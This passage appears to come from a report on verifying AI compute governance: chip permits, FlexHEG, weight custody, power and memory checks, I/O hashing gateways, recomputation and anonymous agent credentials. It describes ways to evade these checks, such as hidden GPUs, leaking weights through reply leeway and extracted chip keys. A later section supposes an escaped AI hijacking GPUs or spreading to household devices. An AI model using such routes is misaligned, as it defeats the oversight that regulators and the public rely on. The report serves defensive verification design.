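Nvidia has objected to such features in principle. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A publicly documented permit system would still be a kill switch, though not a secret backdoor. The Chip Security Act avoids this dispute with a clause that bars reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip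 outside an approved area. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes the clause in *The Chip Security Act*.

Existing GPUs could support a weak form of licensing. The H100 already checks that its firmware is validly signed, and it has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers this the cheapest option but the easiest to defeat, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware interface can access them.

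A stronger design by Petrie needs new chips. It spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Each circuit checks permits on its own, so an attacker would have to disable a great many. A circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

### Rules agreed by several governments

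A permit controls only whether a chip may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design by Petrie and colleagues, would check what the chip is doing. A second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. It monitors every instruction and all data going in or out, and applies whatever rules the parties have agreed on.

A rule might limit any one model to 10^26 operations. To enforce it, the guarantee processor could attach a signed running total to the model's weights. When the weights moved to another chip, the total would move with them, and the guarantee processor there would continue the count. At the limit, every chip with a guarantee processor would refuse to train the model further. The same hardware could confirm which dataset a developer used, or that a certain kind of computation never took place. If someone opens the enclosure,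 the processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The guarantee processor has access to everything, but it only has to report whether the chip followed the rules. Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra so that governments can check that it reveals nothing else.

The AI chip would also need operating licences signed by either all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. A chip stops when its licence runs out, so if every government must sign, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a majority is enough in a group of five, three governments would have to refuse together. The other two would have to accept that risk, and Ansari expects many states to find any remote off-switch unacceptable if others control it.

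A software update could not add FlexHEG to existing chips. The guarantee processor is a separate component, so manufacturers might not have to redesign the AI chip, but someone would have to rebuild the servers around sealed enclosures. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but an attacker who gets past it controls everything. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that strong physical security could take several years.

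### How ready the hardware is

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale, based on published research:

- **Currently deployable:** working systems or functional prototypes exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** there is no clear way to build it.

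Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view.

| Mechanism | Can it be added to existing chips? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Yes, with new firmware | Near-term |
| Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | No | Requires R&D |
| Permits that use existing security features | Yes, but weakly protected | Near-term |
| Permits that could resist a hostile state | No | Requires R&D |
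| Off-switch circuits spread across the chip | No | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Only by rebuilding servers | Requires R&D |
| Approval of each training run by several governments | Unclear | Speculative |

The middle column partly reflects how the designs work and is not part of his ratings. One of his premises, that confidential computing does not support workloads spread over several GPUs, is out of date. Asad and Grunseid have since measured it on eight Blackwell GPUs at once.

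Replacing hardware is the slow part. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If firms started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, developers could keep using older chips without the controls. Ansari also worries that governments may miss their chance, because they can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

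### Licensing the model instead of the chip

A developer can control where its own models run without waiting for new chips. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released in September 2026. As in Red Hat's arrangement, the customer's machine gets the key to the encrypted weights only after it passes attestation. The developer also signs a list of conditions, such as which hardware and software may run the model, and a service called a key broker checks that they are met before it releases the key. The developer can later withdraw access.

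The developer, or whoever runs the broker for it, therefore holds the key that matters. The key holder learns which machines request to run the model, but not what customers do with it. A regulator could require such a system for models it allows only in certain data centres. The system would have no effect on someone who trains a new model or uses one with freely available weights.

OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. But the 91 checks in the public test suite use artificial attestation reports and skip the GPU's signatures, so passing them shows only that the program follows the standard's logic. As with any attestation, someone who has extracted a chip's key could produce a valid signature. A customer who did this could obtain the decryption key on an ordinary computer, copy the weights and keep them after the developer withdrew access.

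## How would a verifier know that no computing was left out?

A company can give a regulator valid proofs and attestations for all the work it declares, and still break the rules with the rest of its GPUs. Suppose it owns 10,000 GPUs and says it needs all of them to answer its users, when 9,900 would be enough. It could train an unapproved model on the other 100, while every reply still comes with a valid proof and every server that handles replies still produces a valid attestation.

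If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, the hidden GPUs perform

1% × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second.

At peak speed, these GPUs would reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. That many operations is enough to train a model with nine billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. At 40% of peak speed, which is more realistic for training, it would take about 290 days. In a larger data centre with 200,000 GPUs, 1% of them (2,000) running at peak speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 58 days.

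The company doesn't need to set GPUs aside. It could use a little time on all of them at night, when fewer people use the service, or do the work in a building that the regulator doesn't know about. A verifier can count, measure and record inside a known building, but it needs inspectors, supply-chain records and intelligence to find an unknown one.

### Counting chips and reading meters

The simplest check is an inventory, in which inspectors count the chips at each site and cameras record any that leave. This detects missing chips but also reveals a data centre's location and size. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than models or code, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But the company in the example would pass this check, because all 10,000 GPUs are where they should be.

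Power meters can show whether the GPUs were working. The verifier then compares the hours they were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

expected GPU-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a GPU reaches. Over 30 days, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours. If the company declares 10^25 operations and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the declared work explains 6.9 million of these hours and leaves about 4% unexplained. At 39% the gap shrinks to 1%, and at 41% it grows to 6%. A mistake of one percentage point can therefore hide the 100 GPUs or put an honest company under suspicion.

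Utilisation is hard to estimate that closely. It ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software. It also varies during a single job. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed changed by 1–2% with the time of day. A verifier could reduce the error by putting a meter on every chip and comparing its power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. But this would take millions of meters and reveal more about the work. Baker and colleagues conclude that measurements from outside the chip suit rules under which a small share of undeclared computing does little harm. Power meters might expose a company that secretly uses a quarter of its GPUs, but would probably miss one that secretly uses 1% of them.

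Limiting network traffic can prevent some violations without measuring the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, the group produces only about 1 megabyte of text a second, so a slow connection is enough to serve users. In a large training run, the groups would have to exchange corrections to the weights after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, these corrections total about 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send at 1 megabyte a second.

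The verifier learns nothing about the models or the users this way. But newer training methods need less communication, and the 100 hidden GPUs would fit inside a single group. A full group of 128 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days at peak speed without exchanging any data with other groups.

### Memory challenges

A hidden model needs memory, so a verifier can check whether the server has room for one. In a memory challenge, the verifier fills the server's memory with random data, which nobody can compress, and then asks for pieces from random places. If the server had kept some memory free for other work, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere and would answer late.

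This resembles locating a chip by signal delay, but over a few metres. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives typical timings. A server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and reading from even a very fast disk takes about 3,000.

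The test reveals almost nothing about the company's work, since the verifier supplied the data. But it interrupts that work, because filling the working memory of a whole group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their disks takes hours. The test also shows only that the memory was full at that moment, so the company could load a hidden model again afterwards.

Another version would let most work continue. The verifier asks for parts of the data that the company says it holds, such as the weights of the declared model. A network tap hashes the answers, so the verifier sees only hashes and response times. Nobody has shown that a device on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

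### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

Even if a verifier misses hidden work, the results are usually of little use until they leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving an AI data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick any of them and require the company to produce the original data and show which declared work it came from.

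The gateway would handle outgoing traffic in four steps:

1. **Clean the packets.** Internet traffic travels in packets, which carry technical details such as port numbers. The sender can choose some of these freely and could use them to hide a message, so the gateway replaces them with random numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
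2. **Hash the contents.** The gateway hashes the packets in groups and sends the hashes to the verifier.
3. **Copy the hashes to the company.** A splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the company an exact copy of what the verifier receives. The company computes the hashes itself and confirms that nothing else went out.
4. **Keep the data.** The company stores the original traffic for later checks.

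The two sides don't need a processor that they both trust. Each supplies its own and watches the output of the other's through splitters, which contain no electronics and are easy to inspect. They also produce the random numbers together. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither can steer the result by choosing its number in response to the other's. They then combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 elsewhere, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100.

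A verifier could still guess short texts from their hashes, because a language model's vocabulary has only around 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could recover meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing longer stretches, such as 100 packets at a time, prevents this.

Storage is cheap but creates a privacy problem. In the wasteful format that chat services use, 100,000 GPUs would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. But the company would have to keep its users' prompts and replies for as long as the agreement required. Someone could steal this archive, even though the verifier would never see it.

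### What the gateway could miss

The gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, which is about 2,600 times too slow for one 100-gigabit link, a typical connection at the edge of a data centre. Nobody has measured how often the system would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Other teams have built some of the parts at full speed, including a switch that cleans packets at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

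The error rates are estimates, not measurements. The sampling formula used for training steps gives 3,200 random challenges a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false. This assumes that each challenge to a false record exposes it.

The AI's own replies are harder to deal with. Because of rounding differences, a verifier that reruns a reply has to accept minor deviations in the text. A cheat could use that leeway to hide information, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second,

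200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the cheat controls every reply. But even at a hundredth of that rate, a nine-billion-parameter model of 18 gigabytes would leak out in about four days.

Exactly repeatable replies would close most of this gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has published software that produces them, reportedly with little loss of speed. The gateway would still miss signals that bypass it, for instance by radio or through power cables. It also couldn't reliably block a very short result, such as a yes-or-no answer.

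### Recomputation between rival states

To use the hashes, someone has to rerun the work behind them. Reruns detect false declarations, because a false account of the model or data will usually give a different result. They also show how much GPU time the declared work needed. If that is nearly all of the time available, little is left for undeclared work. It is hard to find a suitable place for the reruns, because they need the model's weights and the users' prompts, which are confidential.

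Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the prover controls the doors and cables and checks that only the agreed result gets out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* develops this idea for rivals such as the United States and China, using equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. The checks would take place in a sealed area, possibly as small as three racks of servers, inside the prover's data centre. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

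The area would contain three sets of computers with different hardware and software. The prover would trust one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. A check would work like this:

1. The verifier picks a random hash from those it has received and sends it in through a one-way connection.
2. The prover supplies the matching data, along with the model and the settings needed to repeat the work.
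3. Each set of computers confirms that the data matches the hash and reruns the work.
4. Each set then checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether it used an approved model.
5. The three sets compare their results. If they agree, a very short answer goes out, and both sides receive a copy.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful GPUs, which are too complex for a state to inspect fully. Each set therefore pairs its GPUs with a much simpler computer that compares the results. The GPUs receive the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a rigged GPU can't just repeat it.

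A prover that can't supply matching data fails the check. If a rerun gives a different result, or the three sets disagree, the two states have to investigate, because a faulty chip could be the cause. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence, and wants both sides to agree on a procedure beforehand.

Verifiers could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to fool future checks as well as current ones. A state that wants to cheat in secret has to escape detection every time, so random checks can deter it even if each one covers very little.

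Nobody has built this system, but the design aims to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%, and to be ready for installation within weeks or months. It is still unclear how to install and power the sealed area securely, and whether a data centre could account for all its outgoing traffic. Training is harder to cover than inference because the verifier would have to monitor an entire training cluster as one unit or tap the links between its servers, which carry far more data than the connection to the outside.

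In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most open research problems in this field were getting little or no attention. Interest has since grown. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss recomputation, sensors, zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing.

### Six layers

Because each of these checks has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each layer could check all the claims by itself:

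| Layer | Hidden work in a known data centre | Hidden data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of every job | Chips refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Traffic doesn't fit the declared work | Sealed servers refuse forbidden work |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Chips were busier than the declared work explains | Records and inspections follow chips from factory to destruction |
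| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report it | Employees, builders or suppliers report it |
| Interviews | Answers contradict the declarations | Answers contradict the declarations |
| National intelligence | Agents or intercepted messages expose it | Agents or intercepted messages expose it |

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If six independent checks each have a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one finds it is 74% (1 − 0.8^6 = 0.74). The true figure would be lower, because the checks would not be fully independent in practice. For example, a small, loyal team at an isolated site could evade both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

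The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, because anyone who knows of an attempt to defeat the chips' security features could report it. A state would need people to find or create a flaw, tamper with hardware or slip a changed design into a factory. An expert with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about such a design change.

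Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Under one proposal, relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, where they could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew. Because colleagues would make the same visits, the employer couldn't easily tell who had reported something. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on the questions employees would be asked.

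Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start long before the technical layers are ready, but a state can weaken them by choosing loyal employees and limiting what each one knows. Both will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the engineering, since fewer people will know what a company is doing.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps, meters and memory challenges only work in buildings the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A state can hide a building or spread a training run over several small ones, but only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could follow the chips from the factory.

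A verifier wouldn't have to follow every chip. According to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A secret site with 10,000 of these would hold 0.25% of the total. If the verifier had a complete list and asked the owners to show it 1,200 GPUs chosen at random, it would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one from the secret site. The list would reveal who owns the chips and where they are, but not how they are used. An owner might have innocently lost or scrapped a GPU, so a missing one would be a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Older chips are a bigger problem, because a verifier would have to reconstruct where millions of them went.

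Other evidence can point inspectors to suspicious buildings. Satellites can photograph construction sites and detect waste heat. Suppliers' records can show who bought specialised equipment, and financial audits can reveal unexplained spending. A state might build underground or underwater to avoid satellites. But few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and hiring one would create more potential witnesses. Inspectors could also visit declared sites during construction to check for hidden rooms.

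Intelligence agencies can search for hidden computing sites without the other state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But third parties can't easily check secret evidence, and countries with weaker agencies would depend on those with stronger ones. A verifier might become fairly confident that a rival had no hidden site with hundreds of thousands of new chips, but it would have much less reason to be confident that there was no site with a few thousand older ones.

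### Stolen and scattered machines

An AI that had escaped its developer's control would pose a different problem, because the owner of the machines it used would usually be a victim, not a cheat. If the AI hijacked GPUs in a monitored data centre, it would use power and produce traffic that the owner couldn't explain, and the owner would have good reason to help find it. If it rented GPUs under a false name, its computing could be fully declared but recorded as an ordinary customer's work, and the verifier would have to find out who the customer was.

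A verifier would largely be unable to check household devices. Baker and colleagues' framework covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, partly because checking smaller amounts could mean intruding on people's own devices. They suggest that whistleblowers and intelligence might still expose a network of thousands of consumer devices, since running one would probably take many accomplices. However, an AI that spread to these devices by itself might not need accomplices.

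Slow home connections would make it hard for such an AI to train a large new model. But copies of a small model, like those Zhou and Freeman worry about, can run separately with little communication between them. They might run on television boxes, which no chip inventory includes and no data-centre power meter would register. Recording everything that household devices run would require the mass surveillance these methods are supposed to avoid.

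## How can an AI agent show that it answers to someone without naming that person?

An AI agent that rents GPUs under a false name may leave nobody to hold responsible, even if it does all its computing in a monitored data centre. The GPU provider could ask every customer for an identity document, but it would then have a list of who runs which agent. With a selective-disclosure credential, the owner could instead prove that a licensed and insured company is responsible for the agent, and keep the company's name private unless something goes wrong.

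Governments and technology companies developed these credentials for people, mainly to prove their age or identity online. Most of the evidence about them comes from digital identity wallets, and their use by agents is still largely a proposal.

### From issue to revocation

EDPS's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), a guide from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls the main parties the issuer, the holder and the relying party, which is the service that checks the credential. Imagine a firm that needs a licence to run AI agents:

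1. The licensing authority checks the firm's papers, writes the facts into a digital licence and signs it.
2. The firm stores the licence in a wallet, usually a phone app. A secure chip holds a matching private key, so a thief who copies only the file can't use it.
3. When a service asks for proof, the wallet sends the relevant facts and uses the private key to sign a fresh random number from the service.
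4. If someone steals the phone or the firm loses its licence, the authority revokes the credential.

The authority takes no part in step 3, so a wallet avoids, at least in principle, a privacy problem that arises when people log in to a website through an account with a large technology company. That company usually handles each login and can see which services they use.

### Hiding entries with salted hashes

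Suppose the licence has five entries: name, registration number, country, licence class and expiry date. In the simplest formats, the issuer hashes each entry with its own random number, called a salt, and signs the five hashes together with the holder's public key:

credential = Sign(h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, holder's public key).

To prove its licence class, the firm sends the credential, entry 4 and its salt. The service recomputes h4, checks the signature and learns nothing about the other entries. SD-JWT, an internet standard, and mobile documents (mdoc), a format designed for driving licences, both work this way.

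With these formats, the firm sends the same signature, hashes and public key every time it uses the credential, so two services that compare records can see that they dealt with the same holder. If one of them knows the holder's name, the other can learn it. The formats therefore lack unlinkability, the property that nobody can tell that two uses of a credential came from the same holder.

Issuers can hand out batches of single-use credentials, each with its own salts and keys. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, calls this expensive and cumbersome. An agent that dealt with 50 services a day would use 1,500 credentials a month, and the issuer would have to sign them all. Batches also don't help if the issuer cooperates with a service, because the issuer can look up which holder received each signature.

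### Proving that a signature exists

An anonymous credential lets its holder prove that it has a valid signature on certain facts without revealing the signature. The holder makes a new proof for each use. Even if the issuer and the service pool their records, they can't tell whose credential was used, unless the facts themselves identify the holder. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of these systems, describes two ways to build them. One uses special signatures, and the other adds a general zero-knowledge proof to ordinary signatures.

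BBS, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, is a widely discussed special signature. Before each use, the holder disguises the signature with a new random number, then uses a type of proof invented by Claus Schnorr to prove that the disguised version comes from a genuine signature.

A small example shows how a Schnorr proof works. The holder has a secret number, 7. Since 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, the holder can publish the 13 and prove that it knows the 7:

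1. The holder picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The service sends back a random challenge, say 3.
3. The holder computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3.
4. The service checks that 2^3 matches 16 × 13^3. Both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so it accepts.

The random 4 masks the 7, so the answer reveals nothing about it. Someone who didn't know the 7 could prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to guess the challenge or find the secret by trial and error. A BBS proof uses the same method to show that the agent knows the signature and all the hidden entries, without revealing any of them.

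The other approach keeps ECDSA, the signature method that phones and government systems already use. The holder proves in zero knowledge that it has a document with a valid ECDSA signature from the issuer, that the document contains the required fact, and that the phone's secure chip has just signed the service's random number. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) explains that this approach was mostly theoretical until proof systems improved over the past decade. Google's Longfellow and Microsoft's Crescent are recent examples.

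| System | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS with a matching signature on the device | About 10 milliseconds | About 1 kilobyte | Lehmann's rough estimate |
| Zero-knowledge proof over ECDSA | About 400 milliseconds | About 300 kilobytes | Lehmann's rough estimate |
| Longfellow on a Pixel 6 phone | 1.17 seconds | Not given | Reported by its developers |

The Longfellow times come from *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025), which also reports that checking the proof takes 0.68 seconds. Crescent must first prepare each credential once. On a workstation, this takes 20 seconds for an SD-JWT and 140 seconds for a mobile driving licence. All these proofs are far smaller than proofs about AI models because they cover a few signatures and hashes instead of billions of multiplications.

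BBS is much faster, but it needs more people to change their systems. In *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, Moro scores the options against the constraints on European wallets and recommends zero-knowledge proofs based on existing documents, starting with uses such as age checks. Issuers could carry on as before, and a service that couldn't handle the proofs could accept the ordinary document instead. He also worries that quantum computers could break BBS. His scores are judgements based on technical documents, not on interviews or trials.

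Lehmann objects that general proofs over ECDSA are so complex that they are hard to secure, standardise and certify. She points out that issuers run servers, which are easier to update than the chips in people's phones. Issuers could therefore switch to BBS while phones keep using ECDSA. That seems the better long-term design, but Moro's design needs less coordination and is more likely to be deployed first.

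### One owner, one pseudonym per service

Unlinkability creates a new problem, because one holder can pretend to be a thousand. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, propose to prevent this with a secret seed in each credential. The wallet computes

pseudonym = F(seed, name of the service, index),

where F is a function whose results look random to anyone without the seed. One version of F works like the Schnorr example. Suppose the seed is 7 and one service's name hashes to 2. The holder's pseudonym there is 13. At a service whose name hashes to 3, the pseudonym is the remainder of 3^7 after division by 23, which is 2. The holder gets the same pseudonym on every visit to a service, but nobody can tell that 13 and 2 belong together.

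A zero-knowledge proof shows that the seed the wallet used comes from a valid credential. A service can limit how many pseudonyms each holder has by restricting the index. If it allows three accounts, the holder proves that its index is 1, 2 or 3 without revealing which.

The issuer sees only a commitment to the seed, so it can't compute anyone's pseudonyms. It must still make sure nobody registers two seeds. If a seed leaks, anyone who has it can link all the holder's pseudonyms, including old ones.

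Pseudonyms could also help enforce compute thresholds. A company might use ten agents to rent a hundred GPUs each and hide a training run that needs a thousand. If every rental carries the same pseudonym, the provider can add them up without learning the company's name. If the company spread its rentals over several providers, the providers would have to use a common name in the formula and share their totals to catch it, which would also let them follow the company from one provider to another. A company could also rent through subsidiaries, so the issuer would have to give all of them the same seed.

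### Cancelling a credential without tracking its holder

The obvious way to make credentials revocable is to include in each one a web address where services can check whether it is still valid. Hoepman (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, warns that this breaks unlinkability, because the issuer runs the address and can see each check.

Services could instead download the whole list of revoked credentials, so that the issuer doesn't learn which one they are checking. But the holder would still have to reveal its credential's number, which would let services link its visits. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the number. Suppose the revoked numbers are 104, 219 and 350. Each day, the issuer signs the neighbouring pairs, (104, 219) and (219, 350). A holder with number 167 proves that it has a pair signed today, with one number below its own and one above. The service learns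 only that the credential is not on the list.

Another option is to make credentials expire quickly. If a licence lasts one day, the authority can decline to renew it. The authority learns that the holder is still active, but not where it uses the licence. With either option, a thief may have up to a day before revocation takes effect, which is a long time for an agent that can place thousands of orders in an hour.

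### The EU wallet misses its deadline

The largest test of these ideas is the EU digital identity wallet, an app for storing identity cards, driving licences and other documents. EU law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. A Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, has since said that practically no country will meet the deadline and that the wallet should launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)). The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

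The law bars issuers and everyone else from obtaining data that would let them track what people do with their wallets, unless the user explicitly agrees. It also calls for techniques that ensure unlinkability (misprinted as "unlikeability" until a correction in April 2025).

The technical rules rely on salted hashes and ECDSA, with batches of single-use credentials to make linking harder. Lehmann and other cryptographers have told the Commission that this does not meet the law's own requirement, because an issuer and a service can still work together to link a person's transactions. The criticism is mathematically correct, and no setting in the current formats would fix the problem.

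Lehmann gives two reasons for the choice: regulated uses need cryptography from an approved European list, and the secure chips in phones support only ECDSA. Moro adds that auditors and regulators are used to being able to trace a holder after a dispute and see untraceable credentials as a legal risk. The Commission has since published draft specifications for both types of anonymous credential, so a later version of the wallet could add them.

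Hiding entries helps little if a service can demand all of them and turn away anyone who refuses. Henning reports in *Capitals at odds with Brussels over EU identity wallets* that most EU member states wanted compulsory registration certificates, which would let users check that a service asks only for what it needs, but the European Commission resisted. Several countries also opposed the Commission's plan to add a photo to the basic identity data. The Commission withdrew both drafts before a vote in May 2026.

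Google has moved faster, publishing the code for its zero-knowledge age checks in July 2025. These checks let people prove, for example, that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Stapelberg (2025), in *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*, announced an age-check service with Sparkasse, a group of 343 German savings banks. The banks have more than 50 million customers who could use the service. By June 2026, Google had also launched digital identity documents in Brazil, India, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and planned to add some EU countries that summer (PPC Land's *Google Wallet gets EU digital IDs age credential and direct checkout*).

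With Google's system, an ordinary phone can make these proofs in about a second, but that doesn't settle when websites should be allowed to ask for them. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026) reports that about half of US states had age-verification laws by August 2026. More private checks could make it easier to demand credentials everywhere.

### From people to agents

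One well-known proposal addresses the opposite problem of how people can show that they are not AI systems. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and MIT, proposes a credential that proves to a website that its holder is a real person and discloses nothing else. To prevent people from enrolling twice, an issuer must be able to recognise them, and *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a scheme that does this using the pattern of the iris.

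A personhood credential is poorly suited to agents. It shows that a person is behind an account, but the person could hand the account to an agent. The website's operator wouldn't know that an agent was acting or what the person had allowed it to do.

Alan Chan and colleagues propose that each running copy of an AI system carry an identifier that links it to someone accountable. An injured party would then know whom to contact, but the identifier alone wouldn't show what the owner authorised. To fill this gap, South and colleagues (2025) propose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user gave it the necessary permissions.

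Today, many agents use their owner's accounts. An agent that works through its owner's browser looks like the owner to the service, whose records show only the owner's name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that the records show who acted and on whose behalf. Such tokens can build on OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's appointments without their password.

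Payment companies have gone furthest in practice. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission as a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the details of the transaction. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for agents at online checkouts, and Visa has one that lets merchants authenticate an agent. These protocols handle authorisation and don't by themselves hide the owner from everyone involved. The Stop Rogue AI Act would require US standards for agents, but those standards do not exist yet.

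Most work on making agents accountable therefore relies on naming the user. Anonymous credentials can hide the user's identity, but they were not designed for agents.

### An agent rents computing

The following arrangement combines the two using published techniques, although it isn't an existing service and no law requires the licence. A small firm wants its agent to rent up to $5,000 of computing without revealing the firm's name to the provider.

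1. A licensing authority gives the firm an anonymous credential that contains its registration number, its licence class and a commitment to its secret seed. An insurer issues a second credential with the same commitment and the amount of cover.
2. The firm creates a separate key pair for the agent and signs a mandate: the agent with this public key may rent computing for up to $5,000 in the next 30 days.
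3. The agent asks a provider for $1,200 of GPU time. The provider replies with a fresh random number, and the agent signs it with its own key.
4. The firm's wallet, running on the firm's server, makes a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that an approved authority and an approved insurer issued credentials to the same firm, that this firm signed the agent's mandate, that the mandate covers the purchase and that nobody has revoked the credentials.
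5. The wallet also encrypts the firm's registration number so that only a group of outside key holders can read it. The proof covers this step too, so the firm can't encrypt somebody else's number.

The provider learns that the customer has a licence, insurance and enough left to spend. Lehmann estimates that a simpler proof takes 400 milliseconds. This one covers several signatures, so it might take a few seconds, which is a small delay for a rental that lasts hours.

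Each provider can count what the agent spends there, but the agent could still spend its full $5,000 at each of ten providers. To prevent this, the mandate could be worth 50 tokens of $100. Each token gets a tag, computed like a pseudonym from a seed in the mandate and a number from 1 to 50. The proof shows that the number is in this range without revealing it. Providers post the tags they accept to a shared list and reject any tag already on it. This limits the agent to $5,000 across all providers, and the list doesn't show which tags came from the same firm.

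The IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes a similar credential that holders can use only a limited number of times. Only someone with the issuer's secret key can check it, so a provider would have to issue its own credentials or ask the issuer to check each one.

### Revealing the owner after harm

Suppose the agent uses the rented GPUs to attack a hospital. The hospital traces the attack to the provider, which has only an encrypted registration number. The firm encrypted the number with a public key, and the matching private key is split among five organisations, such as a court, a regulator, a data protection authority, an insurers' association and a civil liberties group. Any three of them can decrypt the number together.

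The usual way to split a key is to hide it in a curve. If the key is 42, someone picks a random quadratic formula that starts with 42, such as

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x².

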